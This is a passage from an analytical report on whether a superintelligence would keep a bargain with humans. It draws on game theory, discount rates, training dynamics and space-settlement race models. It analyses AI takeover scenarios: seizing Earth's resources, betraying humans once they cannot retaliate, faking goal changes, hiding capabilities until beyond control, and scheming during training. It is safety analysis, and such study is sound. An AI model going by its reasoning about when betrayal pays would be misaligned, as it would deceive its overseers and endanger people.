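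Peace survives backward induction in their appendix's three-round game, but only because an attacker forfeits its earlier gains there too. If it kept the 8 it had earned in two peaceful rounds, attacking in the third would bring its total to 18, compared with 12 for staying peaceful. Each side would then attack in the third round, and therefore in the second and the first.

The main reason given for expecting trade to continue is comparative advantage. For example, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she still saves money by paying an accountant $300 to do it, because half an hour of her time is worth $500.

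They then imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers and that is better than humans at every task, including repairing its own servers. Any computing power it uses to control repair robots is unavailable for finding primes. It may therefore prefer to hire people for the repairs and pay them with something it can produce with little computing power, such as the formula for a vaccine. There are infinitely many primes, so the AI always has a better use for its computing power than repairs, however intelligent it becomes.

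Salib and Goldstein accept that this fails if human workers use up the resource that limits the AI. An AI short of chips can gain by hiring people, who don't need chips to live, but one short of energy would do better to take over the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

Suppose a repair takes a person an hour, while the AI can do it with ten minutes of computing and 0.05 kilowatt-hours of energy in total. A human body needs 100 watts day and night, so someone who works eight hours a day uses 0.3 kilowatt-hours for each hour of work. Hiring a person saves the AI ten minutes of computing but uses an extra 0.25 kilowatt-hours. Whether this is worthwhile depends on which resource is scarcer.

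Salib and Goldstein suggest that a more powerful AI might end an energy shortage by building fusion reactors, after which chips would be the limit. But the shortage could also shift from chips to energy, because an AI that can build chip factories may find it easier to get more chips than to keep finding more energy, especially if its economy doubles every year or two.

Even if chips remain scarce, there is also an economic objection. Comparative advantage ensures that some trade benefits both sides, but the benefit may be tiny. An employer won't pay a human more than it would cost to have a machine do the same work. If the computing a robot needs for a repair halves every ten years, so does the computing the AI saves by using a human repairer.

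The stopping example follows this pattern, with c halving every decade. Humans never lose their comparative advantage and c never reaches zero, but a system with a discount factor of 0.999 still breaks the bargain after 33 years. Humans are protected only while their contribution exceeds what the system loses by delaying plus what it could earn from their land.

Salib and Goldstein offer some reasons why human work might hold its value. One is the Baumol effect, in which industries that still depend on slow human work can take up a larger share of the economy as others become much more productive. Farming and manufacturing, for example, shrank as a share of output in the twentieth century as they became more efficient. But Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the effect depends on how easily people can substitute the cheaper goods for the ones that still need human work. A superintelligence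 that could do every human job would be a substitute for all human work.

They also concede that human advantages could disappear within years instead of decades, and that in the worst case giving AIs rights would only delay a conflict. One of their remedies is a law against AIs improving at tasks humans still do better. Humans could enforce such a law only while they had power over the AIs.

### Leaving a deposit

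If the bargain must have a last round, the superintelligence could put up something valuable that it would lose by cheating. *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) analyses a scheme in which players can leave money with a neutral intermediary in every round. When the game ends, the intermediary returns the deposits but keeps those of the first player to cheat, so a player near the end of the game still has something to lose.

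Deposits can provably sustain cooperation in a long enough finite game if grim trigger would sustain it by at least a small margin in an infinite one. Players must still meet the usual patience threshold.

A player can build up the stake through small deposits. If the player deposits the same amount every round, the total rises steadily with the length of the game, but the present cost of tying up the money never exceeds a fixed limit. Later deposits are cheaper because the player waits less for the refund. In most of the standard two-player games that Salizzoni and colleagues examine, two or three rounds are enough for the scheme to work.

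A deposit of 4 would rescue the three-year bargain over work and wages. The superintelligence could make it at the end of year two and get it back at the end of year three if it had paid every wage. If it withheld the last wage, it would save 4 but lose the deposit of 4, so it would gain nothing. Humans could then safely work in all three years. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, waiting a year for the refund would cost the superintelligence about 0.19, which is very little compared with gains of 6 in each of the three years.

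A smaller deposit would fail. Salizzoni and colleagues show that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each side always gains in the short run by cheating, the deposit must be at least as large as the temptation in the last round, or G − c in the symbols used here. (They set G to 1 and p to 0.) This minimum is the same however patient the players are and however long the game lasts.

This minimum is very high for the bargain over the Earth. If c has fallen to 0.1 and G is 100, the stake must be at least 99.9. The superintelligence could not save that much from its gains from cooperation, which total only about 15 if c starts at 1 and halves every ten years. It would have to pledge wealth from elsewhere worth about as much to it as everything humans own. A system with factories throughout the solar system might easily have that much to pledge.

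If the intermediary returned the deposit, the superintelligence could seize the Earth the next day. But a deposit that was never returned would give it no reason to behave well. The intermediary could instead invest the deposit and pay the superintelligence an income for as long as humans were unharmed. With G at 100, a discount factor of 0.999 and no further human contribution, the income would have to be at least 0.1 a year.

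Any version of the scheme needs an intermediary that can see what the players do, keep the deposits safe and follow a refund rule fixed in advance. Salizzoni and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme "relocates the commitment requirement rather than removing it". They suggest that a smart contract, a program that releases money automatically under set conditions, could be the intermediary, including when AI agents bargain with each other.

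That might work for AI agents that cannot tamper with the contract. But a superintelligence that controlled the world's computers could rewrite the program or take the deposit back by force, so it would have nothing at stake. No human institution could stop it after the handover. Another superintelligence might be able to, but it would need its own reason to protect humans rather than divide the Earth with the depositor.

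Salib and Goldstein suggest a deterrent that needs no intermediary, an automatic system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. This could hurt an AI much more than people, because most human computing runs on ordinary chips. But humans would have to keep control of the system after handing over everything else, and they would not be powerless while they controlled it.

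## Arguments about whether advanced AI would discount the future

The thresholds worked out so far are the minimum patience a superintelligence would need, not estimates of how patient it would be. Thompson expects it to be very patient, because a digital system can back itself up and so has no natural lifespan.

This inference mixes up life expectancy and pure time preference, which can vary separately. A healthy 20-year-old who expects to live to 90, understands pensions and has a secure job may still spend every pay packet within a week. An 80-year-old may plant an oak that will take decades to mature. The 80-year-old has the lower pure time preference despite having fewer years left to live.

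A long life does not by itself make an agent value the distant future. A system that discounts at 5 per cent a year values an endless income less than 1 per cent more highly than the same income for a century, while one that discounts at 0.1 per cent values it more than ten times as highly. Thompson's argument works well for a system that is already patient, but it cannot show that a system would be patient in the first place.

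The ability to plan far ahead is also different from caring about the far future. A system might forecast the next thousand years accurately and care only about the next ten.

Even a perfectly patient system can act impatiently if it thinks it might be replaced, because of the hazard described earlier. Backups protect against fires and broken hardware, but not against someone changing the system's goals. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that for software, which can easily switch bodies or copy itself, keeping the same goals may be a key part of survival. A system with flawless backups and no pure time preference would still discount the bargain if it thought someone might rewrite its goals and it placed no value on what its altered successor would gain.

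### Goals without a date

A better argument for patience starts from the system's goals. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes a chess robot whose goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. Nothing in this goal makes a game won in the year 3000 count for less than one won tomorrow. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro uses a similar robot to explain that a machine might resist being switched off because it could then win no more games.

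Bostrom's examples include a system that calculates the decimal places of pi indefinitely, and one that maximises the number of paperclips in its future lightcone, the part of space and time that it could ever affect. Neither has a pure time preference, because neither has any reason to prefer an early digit or paperclip to a late one. Both may still want resources early so that they can reinvest them.

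This argument assumes that the goal has no deadline. The assumption is easy to miss because people usually describe such goals in a few words, but "as many paperclips as possible" could also mean as many as possible this year. Bostrom's argument that an AI would try to survive applies to an agent whose goal "extends some way into the future", and he doesn't claim that every goal does. He also mentions that a superintelligence might leave some technologies undeveloped because it had a very high discount rate.

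A very ambitious project wouldn't prove that a system was patient. Bostrom points out that an agent that discounts the future exponentially would not eventually lose interest in sending probes to gather resources in space. When it plans a launch far in the future, it discounts the resources needed for the launch by the same factor as the resources the probe would gather. If each probe gathers more than its launch used, and does so quickly enough, an impatient agent could keep launching them for billions of years.

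Some goals have deadlines. Suppose a system cares equally about every year up to 2200 and not at all about anything later. It gets 10 units of value a year from cooperating with humans and could seize 1,000 units at any time. It loses nothing by waiting until the deadline, so it cooperates until 2200 and then seizes the 1,000. If it needed 30 years to use what it seized, it would act around 2170. Until then, it would appear perfectly patient in any test that involved only earlier dates.

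### What happens when the discount factor is exactly 1

A system that counted every future year equally would have a discount factor of 1, and the sums used so far would stop working. Keeping the bargain would bring c + c + c + …, which grows without limit. If p is positive, breaking it would bring G + p + p + …, which also grows without limit, so the system could not decide by choosing the larger total.

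Researchers who model ideal agents mathematically have to deal with this problem. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) avoids it by giving the agent a fixed lifetime and having it ignore everything afterwards. In *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011), Lattimore and Hutter allow an agent that doesn't discount, but only where the rewards it can expect shrink towards zero in the long run.

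The overtaking criterion is another solution. It compares the running totals of two plans and ranks higher the one that eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. Suppose keeping the bargain brings in 10 a year (c), while breaking it brings in 1,000 in the first year (G) and 5 in each year after that (p). The totals are equal after 199 years, and keeping the bargain is ahead in every later year. In general it moves ahead after (G − p)/(c − p) years, so a system that used this criterion would keep its promise whenever c was greater than p, however large G was.

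A system could also compare long-run averages. Keeping the bargain brings in an average of 10 a year, while the average from breaking it falls towards 5 as the one-time gain is spread over more years. This again favours keeping the bargain, but a long-run average ignores anything temporary. If humans refused to cooperate for 1,000 years after a breach and then gave in, the average would still be 10, so a system that cared only about the average would be indifferent between keeping its word and breaking it. The overtaking criterion would count the income lost in those years against the breach.

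The average is nevertheless closely related to ordinary discounting. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, proves that if an agent's average reward to date and its discounted future reward both converge over time, they converge to the same value. If the distance the agent effectively looks ahead grows in proportion to its age, then whenever one converges, the other does too.

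A perfectly patient agent, one that doesn't discount the future, can also have no best plan. Lattimore and Hutter describe a game in which an agent may collect a single reward, worth 1/2 if it collects at once, 2/3 if it waits one step, 3/4 if it waits two, and so on. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 waits two steps and collects 3/4. An agent that doesn't discount can always do slightly better by waiting one more step, so it has no best time to stop. Similarly, a perfectly patient system would have no best time to seize a prize that grew for ever.

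A real system would probably never face these difficulties. The matter and energy within its reach are finite, which limits the total number of paperclips it could make. Any hazard above zero also brings the effective discount factor below 1. Lattimore and Hutter mention this as one justification for ordinary discounting, since an agent that has a fixed chance of dying at each step and doesn't care what happens afterwards would discount this way.

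### Whether an impatient system would make itself patient

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve one's ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday. Bostrom says he could be a brilliant planner even if he is irrational.

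The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, even a very strange one. Heavy discounting is much less strange than many such goals, so a superintelligence could surely be impatient. The thesis doesn't address how likely that is. An impatient superintelligence may be unlikely because a system able to edit its own code might remove its impatience. Whether it would do so depends on whether its preferences are consistent over time.

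Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, give a simple example of time-inconsistent preferences. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can.) An agent multiplies the value of a benefit t days away by 1/(1 + t), a form of hyperbolic discounting. On Tuesday it will have to choose between a benefit of 16 that day and one of 30 on Wednesday. On Monday it values the 16 at 8 and the 30 at 10, so it prefers to wait for the 30. On Tuesday it values the 16 at 16 and the 30 at only 15, so it takes the 16.

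Someone who understood this agent could exploit it. On Monday it would pay up to 2 to exchange a claim to the 16 for a claim to the 30, and on Tuesday it would pay up to 1 to change back. It would then have its original claim back, minus the two payments. Omohundro argues that a self-improving system would look for all such weaknesses in itself, including those nobody was exploiting yet, and remove them if doing so didn't take too many resources.

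The economist Robert Strotz identified which agents are free of this problem. *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008) explains that if the weight on a benefit depends only on how far away it is, preferences between future dates stay the same over time only with exponential discounting, which uses a constant discount factor, as the threshold formula does. Lattimore and Hutter extend this result to agents whose discounting changes with age. Such an agent is consistent if and only if the relative weights it puts on any two future dates never change. The system with the 2200 deadline meets this condition.

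An inconsistent agent can make itself consistent by freezing its present discount weights. In Miller and Yampolskiy's example, it would replace 1/(1 + t) with 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the number of days since the change. If it did this on Monday, on Tuesday it would still value the 16 at 8 and the 30 at 10, so it would wait for the 30.

The repair also makes this agent more patient. Its weight on tomorrow relative to today becomes (1 + m)/(2 + m), where m is the number of days since the change. This weight is 0.5 on the day of the change, 0.99 after 98 days and 0.9999 after 9,998 days. Without the repair, it would stay at 0.5.

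This could keep a bargain with humans from failing. Suppose a system discounts in this way by the year, c is 20, G is 100 and p is zero. If it expects to seize everything next year, waiting is worth 20 + 50 = 70, so it does better to seize the 100 now. If it could rely on itself to wait at least 78 years, keeping the bargain would be worth more than 100, even if it broke it then. It therefore breaks its promise because it cannot trust its own later decisions. If it froze its discount weights, it would keep the bargain for good, because a steady income with these weights has no finite total.

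The same repair can also be disastrous for humans. Suppose a system cares equally about each of the next ten years and not at all about anything later, and this ten-year window moves forward with time. The system gets 10 a year from cooperating with humans and could seize 1,000. Its best plan is to cooperate for nine years and seize everything in the tenth. A year later the window has moved, and the best plan is again to wait nine years. If the system never notices the pattern, it puts off the seizure forever. Lattimore and Hutter's version of this agent plays the waiting game described above and never collects any reward. If the system froze its weights so that the window stopped moving, it would seize everything in year ten.

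Miller and Yampolskiy think that an AGI whose preferences emerged unpredictably would almost certainly be inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are. This argument is based on how many of the possible ways of discounting are inconsistent, not on how likely a developer or a training process would be to produce them. They also note that an agent that can borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate will discount money exponentially at that rate. A superintelligence with a steady reinvestment return would therefore make consistent choices about resources even if its underlying preferences were inconsistent.

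They also give reasons why an inconsistent AGI might not correct its inconsistency, at least at first. Its creators might have prevented it from changing its goals, or it might hide its ability to do so until humans could no longer control it. It might instead force its later self to comply, for example by making that self less intelligent. If it was racing to claim resources in space, it might be unwilling to spend even the few nanoseconds the change would take. Relativity could also be a problem, because a system that travelled near the speed of light would disagree with its stationary copies about how much time had passed since the change.

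Omohundro doubts that restrictions on self-modification would hold for long, since a system averse to editing its own code might build another system to do the work. But a system may have little incentive to remove its inconsistencies. Bostrom observes that an agent loses little by keeping them if it doesn't expect to meet anyone able to exploit them, which could well describe a superintelligence without rivals. Lattimore and Hutter also prove that an agent whose discounting is nearly consistent loses little from its own changes of plan.

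An impatient system with consistent preferences would lose out, by its own standards, if it made itself more patient. Suppose it discounts at 5 per cent a year and can have 100 now or 150 in ten years. The later amount is worth 92 to it now, so it takes the 100. If it made itself perfectly patient, it would wait for the 150, a loss of 8 by its present standards. Omohundro (2007) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all self-improving systems would protect their goals from modification for this kind of reason. If so, an impatient system would protect its high discount rate along with its other goals.

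An exception arises when other agents can see what a system wants. Bostrom suggests that an agent might make keeping its past commitments a final goal, and let others verify the change, so that they would make deals with it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop this idea in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*. They argue that a system would change its goals if doing so served its old goals better, and that this is likely only if the system cares how others treat it and they can at least partly observe its goals.

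These conditions could hold before the handover. Suppose humans can measure a system's discount rate and will switch it off if the rate is too high for the bargain to hold. If the system discounts at 5 per cent a year, receiving c every year forever is worth about 20c to it, while being switched off is worth nothing. So even by its own impatient standards, it does better to become patient enough for the bargain to hold.

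An AGI that makes itself patient so that humans will treat it better would gain even more by faking the change. In the story that opens Miller and colleagues' paper, an AGI considers pretending but decides that humans would probably catch it. It later worries that it may have hidden a mechanism in its own code that will restore its old goals. After the handover, the superintelligence no longer has to care how humans treat it, so it loses this incentive to be patient. But if the change was real, it is already patient and has no wish to change back.

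### What training rewards

Nobody writes a discount rate into a modern AI system in the way these models suppose. Developers often use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, receives a numerical reward for the results, and changes so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more common. Many reinforcement learning methods include a training discount factor, which determines how much credit an action gets for rewards that arrive later. (Researchers usually write it as γ, the symbol used here for the growth of the human contribution.)

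With a training discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward that arrives 100 steps after an action gives it 37 per cent of the credit that an immediate reward would, and one that arrives 1,000 steps later gives it 0.004 per cent. If a step takes one second, a delay of 69 seconds halves the credit. A superintelligence whose own preferences discounted the future at this rate would break any bargain if there were still something for it to seize.

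But the training discount factor is a setting of the training procedure, and the trained system need not contain it or care about it. Developers often choose it for convenience. Lattimore and Hutter mention that constant discounting is mathematically simple, keeps total reward finite, and lets whoever controls the agent adjust how short-sighted it is. The setting affects which behaviour training reinforces, but many different goals can lead to the same behaviour. A robot that learned to tidy a room under heavy discounting might care about the next minute's reward, care about rooms being tidy at any date, or have no goal that can be described simply.

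Developers also usually divide training into episodes, such as a game, a conversation or a programming task, and reward the system for results within each. Even if rewards aren't discounted within an episode, what happens afterward doesn't directly affect them. If a system gives up 10 points in one episode to do better in the next, it scores lower in the first, and training tends to weaken whatever led it to do so. This is a reason to expect the system to develop goals that don't extend beyond the episode.

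In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines whether training might produce longer-range goals anyway. A goal that extends beyond the episode could arise because it led to good results within the episode. Training would tend to remove such a goal only if it lowered the score. A system that cared about the distant future and understood how training worked might also try to score well so that training would leave its goals unchanged. In that case training would not select against patience, and the system would resemble the patient traitor described earlier.

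Longer episodes would reward planning over longer periods, but even a year-long episode is very short compared with the period the bargain may require. If the annual flow is 1 per cent of G, the system must give a benefit 69 years away at least half the weight of an immediate one. No developer could train a system on tasks that long in real time. How much a superintelligence cared about the next century would therefore depend on how its goals generalised from much shorter tasks, and nobody could infer that from the training settings alone. It might also pick up some human impatience from its training text, which is one reason to measure the preferences of current models.

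### What competition selects for

The arguments so far concern a system that somebody designed or trained. Other arguments concern the systems that survive a long period of competition, whatever their designers intended.

Patient investors tend to get richer than impatient ones because they save more. In *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (1980), Becker models households that have different discount rates and cannot borrow against future wages. Suppose two households discount at 2 and 5 per cent, and capital earns 3 per cent. The first household saves, while the second spends what it has. The first household's saving lowers the return on capital until it reaches 2 per cent, when that household has no reason to save more. By then it owns all the capital, and the second household lives on its wages.

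In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) prove that in economies where nobody could gain without someone else losing, whether a consumer survives in the long run depends only on discount factors and beliefs. A patient investor who forecasts badly can therefore lose out to a less patient one who forecasts well. A superintelligence that predicted events much better than its rivals might survive even if it were somewhat less patient than they were.

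The result may fail when markets are incomplete, meaning that people cannot trade claims on every possible future event. It also depends on property rights. In these models the impatient lose their wealth because they choose to spend it, and nobody can take it back. If superintelligences can seize each other's property, an impatient one that strikes early may take everything before the patient one's savings have grown.

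Selection is also slow among very low discount rates, where it matters most for the bargain. Suppose two investors start with equal spending, can trade freely, forecast equally well and have goals with diminishing returns (η = 1 in the Ramsey rule). If they discount at 2 and 5 per cent, the more patient one accounts for about 95 per cent of their combined spending after a century. If they discount at 0.1 and 0.2 per cent, reaching that share takes nearly 3,000 years. But if the annual flow is 0.15 per cent of G, the investor who discounts at 0.1 per cent would keep the bargain and the other would break it.

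Competition does not necessarily make impatient agents more patient. *Investment in time preference and long-run distribution* (Hayashi, 2019) models households that can pay to become more patient. Those that start with enough patience and capital invest more in patience, so they save more and their consumption keeps growing. Other households do not catch up, and the gap widens.

The economist Robin Hanson has argued that competition will eventually favour agents who take a long view. But natural selection has worked on humans for a very long time and left them fairly impatient. The anthropologist Alan Rogers offers an explanation in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994). A child carries only half of a parent's genes, so a benefit to the child must be about twice as large as a benefit to the parent to do those genes as much good. A doubling over a 30-year generation equals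 a discount rate of about 2.3 per cent a year, and Rogers predicts a long-run rate of about 2 per cent.

A superintelligence with that discount rate would keep its promise only if humans provided at least about 2 per cent of G a year. But an AI that copied itself exactly would pass on all of its goals, not half of them, so Rogers's reason for discounting would not apply. If AIs competed mainly by copying themselves, competition could therefore make them much more patient than evolution made humans.

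Miller and colleagues describe a harsher kind of competition, in which an AGI that does slightly worse than its peers may not survive. They expect the survivors to give up most of their original goals and end up with nearly the same ones, suited to survival and to influencing each other. This competition doesn't necessarily favour patience towards humans, because an agent in constant danger of elimination may have to seize whatever would help it survive the year, even if it cares about the distant future.

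All of these selection arguments assume that AI systems have rivals and that selection has enough time to work. As long as people own the AI systems, market competition selects mainly among the owners, and developers copy the systems that customers find useful. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AIs own property would allow patient systems to accumulate wealth themselves. But a single superintelligence that took control within a few years of its creation would not have gone through such selection, so its patience would be whatever its training happened to produce.

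## Models of space settlement and the pressure to hurry

Even a superintelligence that training had made perfectly patient might have to hurry, because the stars it wanted could move out of reach or someone else could take them first.

### A superintelligence with no rivals

The universe's expansion is accelerating, so a spacecraft that leaves later can reach fewer galaxies than one that leaves today. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord works out how this limits a civilisation that spreads through space. About 20 billion galaxies are still within reach from Earth.

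In *The precipice* (2020), Ord estimates that each year of delay costs about one part in five billion of what humanity could reach. The absolute loss is large, around four galaxies a year, but he argues that the relative loss matters. This is equivalent to a discount rate of 0.00000002 per cent a year, at which it would take about 3.5 billion years of delay to halve what humanity could reach.

Stars also burn their fuel whether or not anyone collects the light. A star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years, so a year's delay wastes roughly a ten-billionth of its output. Adding this loss raises the implied discount rate by half. If p is zero, a system that cared only about how much it eventually collected would still keep a bargain that brought in one part in three billion of G each year.

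Such a system might have a better reason to leave early if it could be destroyed at home. A one-in-a-million chance of destruction each year would cause an expected loss 5,000 times as large as the loss from receding galaxies. It could reduce that risk by sending a few probes to other stars, which it could build without stripping the Earth.

Haste can also add to the risk. If hurrying made the system one percentage point more likely to fail completely, it would lose as much as from 50 million years of delay. Bostrom similarly argues in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that the absolute loss from delay is enormous, but much smaller than the loss from a slight increase in the risk of never settling space at all.

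Claiming resources early doesn't require using them early. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) cites an argument that most of their value lies in the far future, when a colder universe will let computers do far more with the same energy. Using them too soon could reduce how much computing they allow by a factor of 10³⁰. A lone superintelligence therefore has almost no physical reason to hurry and some reason to save its resources.

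### Hanson's race between settlers

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) models rival settlers who spread outwards for so long that only the fastest remain at the frontier. They travel between oases, which are places such as stars where resources are concentrated. They do this by sending seeds, probes that can land at an oasis and build a colony. Each colony grows and then launches its own seeds, most of which fail on the way. Nobody can enforce a claim to an oasis they haven't reached, so the first seed to land gets it.

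Each colony chooses how long to stay, how many seeds to launch, and how fast, far and well protected they should be. Suppose it stays for s years and its seeds then fly x light years at speed v, measured as a share of the speed of light. (A light year is the distance light travels in a year.) The settlers' average speed is

x/(s + x/v).

If a colony launches N seeds and one in A survives the trip on average, the expected number of survivors is N/A. Hanson calls this ratio G, but this report uses G for the one-time gain. If N/A is below 1, the line of settlers eventually dies out. If it is above 1, the settlers could leave a little earlier with fewer seeds and pull ahead. So at the front, exactly one seed from each colony survives on average, however many it launches.

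Suppose a new colony takes ten years to set up and starts with enough resources to build one seed. Its resources then double every year for 20 years, and every two years after that. Finally, it turns all its resources into seeds, which fly at half the speed of light. For every five light years they travel, half of the seeds still working fail.

| Years at the oasis | Seeds launched | Distance at which one survives | Years per generation | Average speed (share of light speed) |
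|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 524,288 | 95 light years | 219 | 0.4338 |
| 30 | 1,048,576 | 100 light years | 230 | 0.4348 |
| 32 | 2,097,152 | 105 light years | 242 | 0.4339 |

Staying for 30 years gives the highest average speed. Colonies that leave a year earlier have to stop more often, and those that stay for another doubling spend too long on it. The differences in speed are tiny, but after 100,000 years the fastest settlers are 90 to 100 light years ahead of the others.

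Whenever seeds fail at a constant rate per light year, as in this example, frontier settlers don't leave until growth at the oasis has begun to slow. Hanson suggests that settlers with these preferences would not leave the Solar System until its economic growth had slowed.

Colonies would also spend far more resources on tougher seeds. If half the remaining seeds failed every ten light years instead of every five, a colony would need to send 1,024 seeds, rather than about a million, for an average of one to survive 100 light years. It would therefore be willing to spend up to 1,024 times as much on each seed.

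Settlers in this model can stay and compose music if they prefer, but they fall behind and their descendants find the best oases taken, so the pressure to hurry doesn't depend on anyone liking speed for its own sake. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. The frontier would leave behind abandoned colonies and resources that take too long to exploit, such as most of a star's mass. Settlers who fell behind would use what they had to catch up instead of building a lasting civilisation.

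### Patient settlers who act impatiently

In the example, a colony with 59 per cent more seeds could send them 3.3 light years farther and still expect one to survive, which would gain it exactly one year on the frontier. A year's delay therefore does as much harm as losing 37 per cent of its seeds, which implies a discount rate of 59 per cent a year.

If a superintelligence applied this rate to the bargain with humans, it would keep its promise only if the annual flow was at least 37 per cent of G. But it might have no pure time preference. Hanson proves that once the wave of settlement reaches a steady shape, its settlers have "infinite patience" about investments whose returns keep up with the wave. They value a benefit that arrives 1,000 years later and 435 light years farther out as much as the same benefit here and now.

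In these models, settlers who remain at the frontier discount anything that stays behind as the frontier moves on, whatever they originally valued. Earth's human population stays behind, so the frontier is further away each time a small yearly payment to them is due. Testing how patiently a superintelligence at the frontier invested in its own expansion would therefore be a poor guide to how it would treat the humans on Earth.

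Hanson, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), asks when such a race would begin. A strong central government could prevent it by making all settlers behave in much the same way. While the region around Earth was growing and innovating quickly, the government could also send richer and more advanced forces to overtake anyone who broke the rules. As growth slowed, it would lose that advantage, and settlers far enough ahead could ignore its threats and rewards.

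The later work is also less bleak about the regions behind the frontier. Hanson assumes that defending an oasis takes far fewer resources than invading one, so if a few colonists at each oasis give up the race and stay, they can develop and hold it. Competition only weakly discourages leaving a few people behind. A region could therefore be full of life after the race has passed, and its character would depend on the rather arbitrary preferences of those who stayed.

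He gives at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5 per cent of humanity's descendants in a million years, but he doesn't claim that any of this is likely. The assumptions include technology that has stopped improving and seeds that cannot reliably cross a million light years in one trip.

### How many generations the race would last

That last assumption matters a lot because selection needs many generations to work. In the example, settlers need about 1,000 hops of 100 light years to cross a galaxy the size of the Milky Way. Sandberg summarises an alternative that he and Stuart Armstrong proposed in *Eternity in six hours* (2013). A civilisation could use a small fraction of one solar system to send self-copying probes directly to every reachable galaxy. Each probe would then build more probes to settle the stars around it. This takes only a few generations,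 so faster designs have little chance to displace slower ones.

Suppose the superintelligence has promised humans a tenth of whatever it creates elsewhere, and each of its colonies in the example sets aside a tenth of its resources for them before launching its seeds. Having 10 per cent fewer seeds delays each generation by about 83 days. After 100,000 years, or some 435 generations, its colonies are a century behind those that set nothing aside, which have already taken the oases its seeds were heading for. Over only two generations, the same loss would put them less than six months behind.

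A superintelligence could also keep its promises later. Guive Assadi, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, discusses this strategy in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* A group whose values put it at a disadvantage could compete as hard as everyone else at first, then pursue those values once it was safe from rivals. Settlers could race to the edge of the reachable universe and give humans what they were promised from the oases behind them, where the resources could no longer help anyone win.

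Carrying the necessary instructions would be only a small disadvantage for a probe. If they slowed it by one part in a billion, it would arrive about a year late after a trip of a billion light years at nearly the speed of light. The reachable universe is finite, so the disadvantage couldn't keep growing forever. But colonies would have to preserve their original goals until the race ended and then act on them where nobody from Earth could check.

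Whether direct launches are possible depends partly on dust. If the chance of hitting a dangerous grain is the same in every light year, the number of probes needed grows exponentially with distance. Sandberg finds that this usually creates a fairly sharp distance limit. A few spare probes are enough below it, but the number needed well beyond it is enormous. He also points out that his model with Armstrong wasn't designed to find the fastest strategy, so competition within a civilisation might lead to a different one.

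### How much it is worth spending on speed

A race could waste a lot even if it lasted only a few generations, because rivals might burn most of their resources to go slightly faster. Sandberg calculates that if a settler makes a fraction f of its resources into probes and converts the rest perfectly into energy to launch them, the probes travel at √(1 − f²) times the speed of light.

| Share of resources made into probes | Speed (share of light speed) | Years behind a light beam after 100,000 light years |
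|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0.866 | 15,470 |
| 10 per cent | 0.995 | 504 |
| 1 per cent | 0.99995 | 5 |
| 0.1 per cent | 0.9999995 | 0.05 |

Cutting the share from 50 to 10 per cent gains nearly 15,000 years, but cutting it from 1 to 0.1 per cent gains only five years and gives up nine-tenths of the probes. Probes made of ordinary matter probably couldn't go that fast, because dust and radiation would destroy them.

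Sandberg also concludes that powering a very fast expansion would take only a tiny part of what it could reach. By his formula, one solar system has enough mass to launch about 54 million kilograms of probes at each of the 10²² stars he counts in the reachable universe, at 96 per cent of the speed of light. (The paper gives a tenth of that amount, which would still be plenty for the 30-gram payload he uses in one example.) Hanson does not estimate what share of the commons his settlers would burn.

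However, rivals that can't go any faster can still send more probes. Sandberg compares these to lottery tickets, since each gives its owner another chance of arriving first. Unlike speed, the number of probes is limited only by the resources available to make them.

In a simple model of the race, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Two equal rivals will each spend a quarter of the prize's value, or half in total, and ten will spend 90 per cent in total. But if two rivals each own half a solar system and the prize is a galaxy, a quarter of the prize is billions of times more than either owns, so each spends everything it has.

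Both sides of the argument about waste could therefore be right. Such a race would burn a negligible part of the universe, but that part would include the place where the race started, so the small average loss would not help the people who live there.

### Why racing can mean waiting

A race doesn't always reward whoever leaves first. A probe that sets out d years late still wins if

d < L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂),

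where L is the distance in light years, v₁ is the speed of the earlier probe and v₂ is the speed of the later one. Over a billion light years, Sandberg notes, it is worth waiting a year to increase a speed close to that of light by one part in a billion.

In one of his examples, a group with 80 per cent of a solar system's resources launches immediately for a target 200 light years away. It travels at 0.83 of light speed and arrives after 240 years. A poorer group can reach only 0.55 of light speed, so launching immediately would get it there after 361 years. But if it first settles nearby space and gathers resources there, it can arrive after 214 years. It arrives first only if it gathers for between seven and 40 years.

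If two competing groups start from the same place and can each see what the other is doing, the one with more resources can copy each of its rival's launches at a slightly higher speed and take everything. Both groups might therefore wait until their technology stops improving, although the weaker one would be tempted to launch early in secret.

A rival that waits to settle space may be no safer for humans than one that leaves at once, because it uses the time to turn nearby matter and energy, including the Earth's, into launch capacity. A superintelligence could be willing to wait centuries to launch its best probes and still be unwilling to leave the land and oceans alone for a year.

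### When patience wins and when speed does

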